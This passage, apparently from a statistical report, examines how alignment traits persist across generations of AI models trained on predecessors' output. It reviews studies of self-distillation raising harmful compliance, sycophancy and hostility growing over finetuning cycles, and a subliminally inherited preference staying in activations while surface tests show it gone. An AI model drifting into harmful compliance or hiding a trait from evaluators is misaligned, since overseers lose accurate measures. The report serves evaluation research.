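where g is now the typical movement per generation. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every possible path of the fixed point, even if it knows a and uses later generations to estimate earlier fixed points. For g = 0.02, the formula gives 0.27 in the running example. The result requires at least 16 generations, and with movement this slow the proof needs about 34.

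### Sharing information across recipes

A developer may have several lineages, each with its own recipe. Estimating each recipe separately leaves little data for each estimate, but assuming the same retention factor for all of them can be worse. *Estimating long-run relationships from dynamic heterogeneous panels* (Pesaran and Smith, 1995) compares ways to combine groups with different coefficients. When present values depend on past ones, as in a lineage, the pooled estimate converges to the wrong value and can be highly misleading. Pooling gives an unbiased estimate of the average coefficient when there is no such dependence and the coefficients vary at random.

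For example, suppose half of a developer's lineages have a = 0.5 and half have a = 0.95, so the average is 0.725. All have settled around the same known fixed point with q = 0.1. The pooled regression gives more weight to lineages that vary more around the fixed point, and those with a = 0.95 have nearly eight times the variance of the others, so the pooled slope is 0.90.

Regressing each change on the previous one, with an older change as the instrument, errs in the opposite direction. Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Heterogeneous Autoregressions in Short T Panel Data Models*, derived the value this estimate converges to when retention factors differ. Fast-contracting lineages get more weight because their successive changes are more strongly related. In the example, the estimated retention factor is 0.53. The two methods give half-lives of 6.6 and 1.1 generations for the same lineages, and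 neither matches the half-life of any lineage in the group.

Pesaran and Yang found a similar disagreement in American earnings. Two standard estimators that assume everyone's earnings are equally persistent gave about 0.3 and 0.9. Their own method, which lets persistence vary between people, put the average between 0.57 and 0.73. It uses only the correlations between changes one step apart, ρ₁, and two steps apart, ρ₂:

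average a = (1 + 2ρ₁ + ρ₂)/(1 + ρ₁)

In the mixed example this gives 0.725, the correct average. The method needs only four scores per lineage, or five to also estimate the variance of *a*. But the simulations used at least 100 series, and with 100 series of five scores the estimated variance was often negative. The method also assumes that scores have no measurement error, that no lineage runs away, and that every lineage settled long before the first observation. A developer with a handful of new recipes can't count on meeting any of these conditions.

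With few recipes, a hierarchical model is more practical. It treats each recipe's retention factor as a draw from a common distribution and pulls each estimate toward the average of all of them, more strongly when the estimate is imprecise. Suppose the developer has four recipes, each with one lineage like the far start, and the true retention factors have a standard deviation of 0.1 across recipes. Each recipe's own estimate has a standard error of 0.18. The best weighting puts 24 percent on that estimate and the rest on the average, which reduces the typical error to about 0.12.

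Four recipes provide little information about how much retention factors vary, so the estimate of that variation depends mostly on the developer's prior. If the prior makes the variation too small, the hierarchical model will pull its estimate for a dangerous recipe toward the harmless average. The model also assumes that the developer has no reason to expect any particular recipe to differ from the rest, which is doubtful for a recipe that introduces a new kind of training.

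The evaluator can also assume that recipes share some parameters but not others. *Pooled mean group estimation of dynamic heterogeneous panels* (Pesaran, Shin and Smith, 1999) describes a method that gives all groups the same long-run relationship but lets the short-run coefficients and noise differ. For alignment, this could mean that an extra hour of data review raises the fixed point by the same amount under every recipe, while the speed of approach varies. The method was designed for panels with many groups and many periods. Pesaran and Smith note that comparing groups at one time can also estimate long-run effects, without estimating a. But the lineages must have settled near their fixed points, and eight generations are too few for that when a = 0.9.

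### Crossing recipes with predecessors

An experiment can replace most of these assumptions. A developer who has an old and a new recipe, and an old and a new model to serve as predecessor, can train all four combinations of recipe and predecessor. Ordinary development produces only two of them, the old recipe with the old predecessor and the new recipe with the new predecessor.

The table gives the successors' expected scores and the differences between them. The old predecessor scores 0 and the new one scores 0.5. Both recipes have a = 0.9, but the new recipe raises the fixed point from 0 to 1.

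| | Old predecessor | New predecessor | Effect of predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| New recipe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Effect of recipe | 0.10 | 0.10 | |

The two ordinary combinations differ by 0.55, but the developer can't tell from their scores alone how much of that comes from the recipe. With all four combinations, the developer can read the recipe's effect down a column and the predecessor's effect along a row. Dividing the predecessor's effect by the difference between the predecessors' scores gives a = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The fixed point cancels out of this calculation, as it did for pairs of lineages with opposite starts.

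If q = 0.1 and evaluation is perfect, the developer needs seven successors per combination, or 28 training runs, to detect a recipe effect of 0.10 with 80 percent power in a one-sided test. With evaluation noise of r = 0.1, the developer needs 52 runs. Showing that a is below 1 takes 100 runs even with perfect evaluation, because a gap of 0.5 between predecessors shrinks by only 0.05. If the predecessors were 2 apart, eight runs would be enough. Few developers could afford even eight extra runs at full scale, so the experiment is realistic mainly for small research models.

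The developer also needs precise scores for the two predecessors. If the developer evaluates each one only once, with r = 0.1, the measured difference of 0.5 has an error of 0.14, and errors of up to that size in either direction would put the estimated retention factor anywhere from 0.70 to 1.25. Retesting two models takes less compute than training more successors. The developer should use the same test and judge for all four combinations, and record every successor before applying any release threshold.

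### When the recipe's effect depends on the predecessor

The two recipes may also have different retention factors. Suppose the new recipe instead has a = 0.5 and a fixed point of 0.2. A successor trained with it then scores 0.10 if it starts from the old predecessor and 0.35 if it starts from the new one. Compared with the old recipe, the new recipe is 0.10 better with the old predecessor and 0.10 worse with the new one. Statisticians call this dependence on the predecessor an interaction. In the linear model, it equals the difference between the retention factors times the difference between the predecessors' scores, here −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20.

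Averaging over both predecessors would show no effect of the recipe. A developer who tested only the better predecessor would reject the new recipe, and the next few generations would seem to confirm that choice. Starting from 0.5, the old recipe gives higher expected scores for eight generations, but it leads back to 0, while the new one settles at 0.2. In this case, the developer can learn more about the long run by studying one transition properly than by directly comparing eight-generation lineages.

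Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a recipe effect of the same size. If the retention factors differed by only 0.1, the interaction would be 0.05 and the developer would need about 400 runs to detect it.

An interaction can also arise because the developer tuned the new recipe to the new predecessor, for instance by writing instructions that suit it, or because the old model lacks an ability that the new recipe requires. Even without an interaction, a newer predecessor is probably more capable as well as differently aligned, and the experiment measures both effects together. The developer could avoid this by replacing the old predecessor with a copy of the new one that has an induced deficit, and using the controls described for the ladder. However, this again raises the doubt about whether an induced flaw behaves like a natural one.

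### How far a lineage falls behind its fixed point

A developer who knows that every recipe contracts still needs to check how closely the lineage follows a moving fixed point. By the lag formula, if the fixed point moves by 0.05 per generation, the lineage ends up 0.1 behind it when a = 0.5, 0.5 behind when a = 0.9 and 1.7 behind when a = 0.97. The lag depends on how fast the fixed point moves relative to how fast the lineage contracts, so even slow movement can produce a large lag if contraction is slow enough.

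When recipes get worse from one generation to the next, scores lag behind the falling fixed point, so current scores look better than the current recipe can sustain. Suppose commercial pressure lowers the fixed point by 0.05 per generation, with a = 0.9. The score eventually stays 0.5 above the next recipe's fixed point and 0.45 above the current one's. If the developer then froze the current recipe, the score would still fall by another 0.45, raising the odds of failure by 57 percent.

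Two theoretical results from 2026 extend the formula to irregular movement. Both come from reinforcement learning, where a program must keep updating its estimate of future reward as conditions change. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) shows that if successive maps differ by at most δ at any score, the fixed point moves by at most δ/(1 − a). If such changes continue in the same direction, the lag can approach δ/(1 − a)². With a = 0.9, a recipe change that lowers every successor's expected score by 0.01 moves the fixed point by 0.1, and repeating it every generation makes the lag approach 1.

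Khodadadian adds noise. In the notation used here, the expected squared distances between score and fixed point, summed over T generations, are at most

d(0)²/(1 − a) + Tq²/(1 − a²) + W/(1 − a)²

where d(0) is the starting distance and W is the sum of the squared movements of the fixed point. The middle term is T times the long-run variance, so it is the spread that the lineage would have anyway. The last term shows that the pattern of movement matters as well as the total. A total movement of 0.4 in one jump gives W = 0.16, while eight steps of 0.05 give only 0.02.

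For nine generations that start at the fixed point, with a = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the eight steps contribute 2.0 to the bound and noise contributes 0.47. The steps actually contribute only 0.31, because the lag hasn't had time to build up. The bound is therefore much too pessimistic for a short lineage, but it becomes more accurate over many generations.

Several assumptions behind these results fail for AI lineages. Khodadadian fixes the sequence of maps in advance, while developers revise a recipe after seeing how the last model turned out. He allows the noise to be correlated between generations but requires it to average zero, whereas a flaw in a dataset shared by several generations would push them all the same way. He also assumes linear maps, which rules out a basin of attraction with an edge. Zhang allows nonlinear maps but no noise.

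Both results also require every map to contract by at least a known amount. In reinforcement learning, the designer ensures this by choosing a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Developers don't choose a lineage's retention factor in that way, and the evaluator is still trying to find out whether it is below 1. If a developer used a recipe with a = 1.2 for three generations, any existing distance from that recipe's fixed point would grow by 73 percent, and neither bound would apply.

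## What published AI model lineages allow one to estimate

Most of the many multi-generation experiments on AI systems published in 2026 measure text statistics or a model's internal representations. A search found few chains that score values, honesty or harmful behaviour directly, and the papers on them report too little data for a full fit of the linear model. One series has enough published data, but it measures how varied a small model's predictions are.

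### One model fed its own output

The chain that takes the least compute involves no training. Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, gave a model a sample and repeatedly fed its output back in as the next input. They measured how far each output was from the original sample. This distance rises and then levels off, and they summarise it with a "contraction rate" λ and a "drift floor", the level it reaches.

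In the linear model without noise, the distance from the starting score is

|x(t) − x(0)| = |θ − x(0)| × (1 − aᵗ)

The drift floor is therefore the distance from the start to the fixed point. Despite its name, λ corresponds to the retention factor a, because a smaller λ means a stronger pull.

In one experiment, Łapacz and Pawlak trained small image generators on 100 to 10,000 images and ran a chain of 40 rounds from each starting image. Images from the training set stayed close to where they began, while unseen images moved 1.5 to 2 times as far. Łapacz and Pawlak use this difference to detect whether a model has seen a particular sample. More than 90 percent of the unseen images ended closer to the training set than they started, so the fixed points seem to lie near the training data.

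A random walk's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of time, so it can seem to level off even without a pull toward a fixed point. After 15 steps the distance is 3.9 step lengths, and the next step adds only 0.13. Distinguishing a pull from a random walk requires long chains or many starting samples, and this design can easily supply both. But it estimates how one model rewrites text or images, without any successor model inheriting from it.

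The same limit applies to older work on chains of rewriting. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass a text from one to the next and tracked its toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The texts moved toward attractors, which were stronger for toxicity than for length. Toxicity is at least related to alignment, and with enough starting texts an evaluator could estimate a, θ and q for it, but the estimates would describe only the texts.

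### What copying alone would produce

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), Gilestro supplies something the other studies lack, a calculated null hypothesis. He treats a model's knowledge as a set of items, each with a frequency. The successor sees n samples of its predecessor's output and adopts the frequencies it observes. Population geneticists call this neutral drift, because chance alone changes the frequencies. Diversity H is the probability that two random samples are different items, and its expected value after t generations is

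E[H(t)] = H(0)(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 200, diversity contracts toward zero with a retention factor of 0.995, but each item's frequency follows a random walk between 0 and 1, with no tendency to rise or fall. An evaluator who measured only diversity would therefore find contraction in a lineage where no behaviour tends to return to a fixed point.

The same reasoning gives a baseline for the generation noise q. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are flawed, and its successor learns from a sample of 10,000 of them and reproduces the sample's flawed share exactly. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the standard deviation of the change in log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), or about 0.1, which is the value of q in the running example.

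Real networks copy imperfectly. In Gilestro's experiments, two kinds of sequence generator gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost diversity more slowly than neutral drift predicts. An image generator favoured its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. Without real data, it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, but with about 10 percent real data it kept all thirty.

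Adding m real samples to n inherited ones each generation pulls an item's expected frequency toward its frequency in the real data, with a retention factor a = n/(n + m). Gilestro shows that the diversity a lineage keeps depends on the number of real samples rather than their share, and that ten per generation preserve about 95 percent of it. The speed of return does depend on the share. With ten real samples and 200 inherited ones, a is 0.952. With ten real samples and 20,000 inherited ones, the lineage keeps the same diversity in the long run, but a is 0.9995 and the half-life is about 1,400 generations, so eight generations would look like a random walk.

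Gilestro simulated 100 independent lineages and knew every parameter in advance, so he could check the formulas to within 0.5 percent. This makes his study good for testing estimators, though it is about diversity rather than alignment.

### A full fit to one published series

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained generations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text from their predecessors and reported the entropy and perplexity of every generation. Entropy is the average uncertainty of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts real text, so lower is better.

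Zhang reports that entropy falls before perplexity worsens, and also tracks how far the internal representations move between generations. In a contracting lineage without noise, each squared movement is a² times the previous one. With noise, the variance of the movements levels off, at 2q²/(1 + a) for a single score. Shrinking movements are therefore consistent with contraction, but a training recipe that changes less with each generation would also produce them.

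The early generations are a problem because their training recipe may not be constant. In a related experiment on simple children's stories, Zhang's planned schedule raises the share of model-written text by 25 percentage points each generation, reaching 100 percent in generation 4. The median lineage in that experiment also lost half its starting entropy by generation 4, so the schedule may partly explain the timing. If GPT-2 followed the same schedule, only generations 4 to 10 have a constant recipe. With no real data, the entropies for those generations are 1.25, 1.05, 0.94, 0.87, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.78.

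Regressing each of these values on the one before gives

x(t+1) = 0.305 + 0.599x(t)

The estimated retention factor is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.013, and the fixed point is 0.305/0.401, or 0.76, with a standard error of 0.008. The typical gap between the fitted line and the data is 0.005. About half of the variance in these gaps could come from rounding the published values to two decimals, so 0.005 is an upper limit on the random change within this run.

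Kendall's correction for short series does not apply here, because it assumes a settled series and this one starts about a hundred times its noise level away from the fixed point. The correction would add (1 + 3 × 0.60)/6, or 0.47, and raise the estimate to 1.07, which would imply a runaway process. Calculating the bias from the actual starting value gives less than 0.001, so the estimate stays at 0.60.

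A random walk with steady drift fits far worse, with random steps of about 0.07 and a log likelihood 16.6 lower. The Dickey–Fuller t statistic is about −32, far beyond any plausible threshold even for six transitions. This series contracts by every test in the earlier sections.

But the conclusion doesn't hold for other measurements of the same models. The table shows the same regression for their perplexity, and for a second lineage whose training data included 10 percent real text.

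| Measurement, generations 4 to 10 | Estimate of a | Standard error | Estimated fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, no real text | 0.60 | 0.013 | 0.76 |
| Logarithm of perplexity, no real text | 0.79 | 0.009 | 5.8 (perplexity of about 320) |
| Perplexity, no real text | 1.00 | 0.013 | none |
| Entropy, 10 percent real text | 1.12 | 0.14 | 1.33, moving away from it |

The first three rows describe the same seven models. Perplexity rises by about 26 every generation with no sign of slowing, so it looks like pure drift, but its logarithm looks like contraction toward a level the lineage hasn't reached. Each standard error is about 0.01, but the estimates differ by up to 0.4. The standard errors cover random noise around a line, but not the choice of measure or scale.

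In the fourth row, entropy rises from 1.79 to 2.21. The estimate suggests a runaway, but the 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 also allows fairly fast contraction. Alignment evaluators should expect results like this, since most alignment scores will be at least this noisy.

Including the early generations also changes the first row. Fitting all ten transitions gives a = 0.80 and a fixed point of 0.32, less than half the level at which entropy seems to settle. The fit includes the effect of the changing data mixture in its estimate of inheritance.

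Zhang reported only one GPT-2 run per recipe, so we can't tell from the data how much a second run would differ. Final entropy had a standard deviation of 0.021 across the five runs of the children's-story experiment, while the GPT-2 fit implies a long-run spread of only 0.006. The two experiments used different models, but the comparison suggests that noise within a single run poorly predicts how much runs differ.

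None of this measures alignment, and neither does the drift index that Sahoo and colleagues use for self-improving systems. That index combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and output distribution, so it rises when a model's answers change, whether they become better or worse.

### A preference passed on through numbers

A trait that successors can inherit is a closer substitute for alignment. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to prefer owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out all words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, and had that copy generate numbers for the next one. Earlier work had shown that a preference can survive one such step, an effect called subliminal learning. Vo and colleagues continued for ten generations in three lineages.

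All three starting models mentioned owls in every answer when asked to choose an animal. The pooled rate fell to 100 out of 180 answers in the first generation and 38 out of 180 in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The starting models had learned from text about owls and every later model learned from numbers, so the first step also changed the type of training data.

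Vo and colleagues compared two explanations for the decline from generation 1 to generation 10. In one, the rate decays toward zero, retaining 91 percent of its value each generation (a half-life of 7.3 generations). In the other, it approaches a floor of 23 percent, retaining 73 percent of its distance from the floor each generation (a half-life of 2.2 generations). By generation 30, the rate would be about 3 percent under the first explanation and 23 percent under the second.

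When a low rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion, its log-odds drift downward by a nearly constant amount at each step, like a random walk with a negative intercept. If the rate instead approaches a floor above zero, its log-odds contract toward a finite fixed point.

The Akaike information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters, favours the floor, with a score of −68.0 against −64.2 (lower is better). But with ten data points, the usual small-sample correction changes these scores to −60.0 and −60.2, which are nearly equal. Vo and colleagues also conclude that ten generations can't separate the two explanations. They add that the data points aren't independent and that they chose two of the three lineages because those lineages' starting models produced unusually many usable number sequences.

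Evaluation error is relatively easy to estimate here. With 180 answers, the sampling error in generation 10 is about 0.18 in log-odds, roughly the same as the average decline per generation (0.17). Each lineage has only 60 answers, which gives an error of about 0.32. All three lineages start at 100 percent, so a cannot be estimated from differences between their starting scores.

The models' activations give a different result again. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl preference. The share of this movement retained per generation rose from 0.955 in the first half of the chain to 0.985 in the second. A single retention factor can't describe this rise, but a mixture of fast and slow components could.

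Removing the standard system prompt, the general instruction at the start of a conversation, reduced owl mentions in generation 10 to 0 of 180, but the internal measurement remained positive on every prompt. An evaluator who tested only without the system prompt would have reported that the trait was gone.

### Traits that fade or grow

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) covers traits more closely related to alignment. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues studied seven traits, including sycophancy, hostility toward humanity and a general tendency to give harmful advice. They trained each generation on its predecessor's output for up to 20 cycles, and another model scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100.

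When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits mostly faded or stayed level. In one set of 270 runs, which trained models on generated documents, a trait grew in 12. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as having grown if its score was at least 15 points above its starting level in any cycle from the fourth onward. A noisy series has several chances to cross that threshold, so some of the 12 may be due to noise.

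Roe and colleagues took several cases of growth from a different set of experiments, which used conversational answers, and repeated them with the same recipe and starting model but new random seeds. Growth returned in none of ten repeats for a superstitious optimism and in five of ten for sycophancy. Since the team had picked these cases for their growth, some regression to the mean was likely. The repeats are still useful for estimating noise. The spread among the ten scores in a given cycle combines accumulated generation noise with evaluation error, and retesting the same models would separate the two without any assumption about a or θ. But the paper presents most trajectories as curves, so a reader can't do this calculation from the published text.

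The clearest result is that trait growth depends on the training recipe. Traits grew reliably across many settings when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights and trained the new model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. The same trait can therefore seem to contract under one recipe and diverge under another. Vo and colleagues also restarted every generation, so the slow decay they found may not apply to a company that keeps training the same weights.

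### Chains that measure harmful behaviour

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, measured compliance with harmful requests directly. Repeated training on its own output raised the Phi-4 model's compliance on one benchmark from 26 to 94 percent, and the Qwen3 model's from 31 to 97 percent. In log-odds, alignment fell by about 3.8 for Phi-4 and 4.3 for Qwen3. They ran three random seeds.

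Changes this large can't be evaluation error. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the stage of training with the highest combined score on two benchmarks, so the final rates somewhat overestimate a typical endpoint. The start and end rates alone also don't show whether the decline was a steady fall, a runaway, or contraction toward a very low fixed point. The team found that models eventually produce nonsense if training continues, so a lineage may not be able to stay at a high compliance rate reached near the end.

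*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked the refusal rates of three models through 500 steps of self-training with two methods, and its results look more like convergence to a fixed point. Refusals of harmful requests fell by about 25 percentage points and levelled off between 70 and 75 percent, with similar curves whatever the starting rate.

If models started at different rates and ended at about the same one, that would be good evidence of contraction, because the gap between models doesn't depend on θ. For example, if two of the models had started at 95 and 99 percent, which are 1.65 apart in log-odds, and both ended between 70 and 75 percent, they would be at most 0.25 apart, and no more than 15 percent of the gap would remain. But if they had started close together, the same final range would be weak evidence, since parallel declines could also produce it. An evaluator therefore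 needs each model's exact starting and final rates. Even then, the estimate would describe steps within one training process, and the curves could also flatten because the schedule trains more gently toward the end.

Refusal scores are also noisy, even when the models don't change. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran the same test three times on the same stored models from before and after self-training. The test had 50 requests with four answers each. The measured changes in the refusal rate were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points, and the second was statistically significant on its own.

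The standard deviation of the three changes is 6.1 points. Each change includes the errors of two scores, so r is about 4.3 points per score. With only three runs, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about half that value to six times it. *Phantom Gains* concludes that self-training changed refusals by less than about eleven points in either direction. The experiment provides one of the few direct measurements of r in self-training, but it can't be used to estimate a.

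### Successive releases

Commercial release histories can supply alignment time series, but only very short ones. *The Moving Target* (2026) measured 40 changes between neighbouring releases of open chat models on several trust benchmarks. These changes form 20 series of two changes each, which is too few to estimate a standard error for a from any single series.

The average size of a change was 8.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 expected from sampling alone. If the changes are roughly normal, the part not due to sampling has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, and the evaluation error is about 2 points per score. Nearly half the changes were declines, and truthfulness fell by an average of 3.1 points per release. The 9.6 points are at best a loose upper limit on q because they include every deliberate change of recipe. The releases also may not form lineages.

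*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers two releases from each of four model families, which gives one change per family. The share of attacks that produced a harmful response rose by 8 percent for GPT models and 10 percent for Claude models, and fell by 7 percent for Pixtral and 5 percent for Qwen. Claude had the lowest expected harm in both phases and Pixtral the highest, so the gap between them narrowed.

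With one change per family, the data can't distinguish contraction toward a common level from regression to the mean, which would also bring the extremes closer together. They also can't show whether the four companies, which use different recipes, have different fixed points.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have the same problem. The card for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, covers only one change, so one can't tell from it whether the next improvement would be smaller.

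### Which numbers are missing

The table lists what the published figures can determine. A "start" here is the first score of a lineage under a constant recipe.

| Study | Length of each series | Repeats | Range of starts | What the figures support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łapacz and Pawlak | up to 40 rounds | many samples | wide | a and θ for one model's outputs |
| Zhang, GPT-2 | 7 generations | one run per recipe | one start per recipe | a and θ for entropy, no spread between runs |
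| Vo and colleagues | 10 generations | 3 lineages | almost none | r, and a only for an assumed θ |
| Roe and colleagues | up to 20 cycles | up to 10 | several traits and data sizes | q, if they released every score |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | first and selected score | 3 seeds | two main models | direction of change |
| *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* | 500 steps | 3 models, 2 methods | uncertain | a rough θ, if the levels persist |
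| *The Moving Target* | 3 releases | 20 series | varied | r and a loose upper limit on q |

No study in the table allows one to estimate all four parameters for an alignment trait. The most useful missing figures are often ones the researchers must already have, such as the number of harmful answers for each model in each generation and repeat. Vo and colleagues have released the files behind their results, so an evaluator could refit their lineages with a proper model of sampling error. But more precise fitting would not supply the missing range of starting points.

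One additional experiment could help show whether the owl preference has a floor of 23 percent or decays to zero. Vo and colleagues could start new lineages with a weak preference, at a rate of 10 percent. If the floor is real and the map is the same at low rates, the rate should rise to about 18 percent after three generations. If the trait decays to zero, the rate should fall to about 8 percent. With 180 answers, sampling error would be at most about 3 points, so three generations started below the supposed floor could distinguish these outcomes better than ten started above it. The team would still need several lineages to average out the generation noise, and would have to check that a deliberately weakened preference is passed on in the same way as one that has faded over ten generations.
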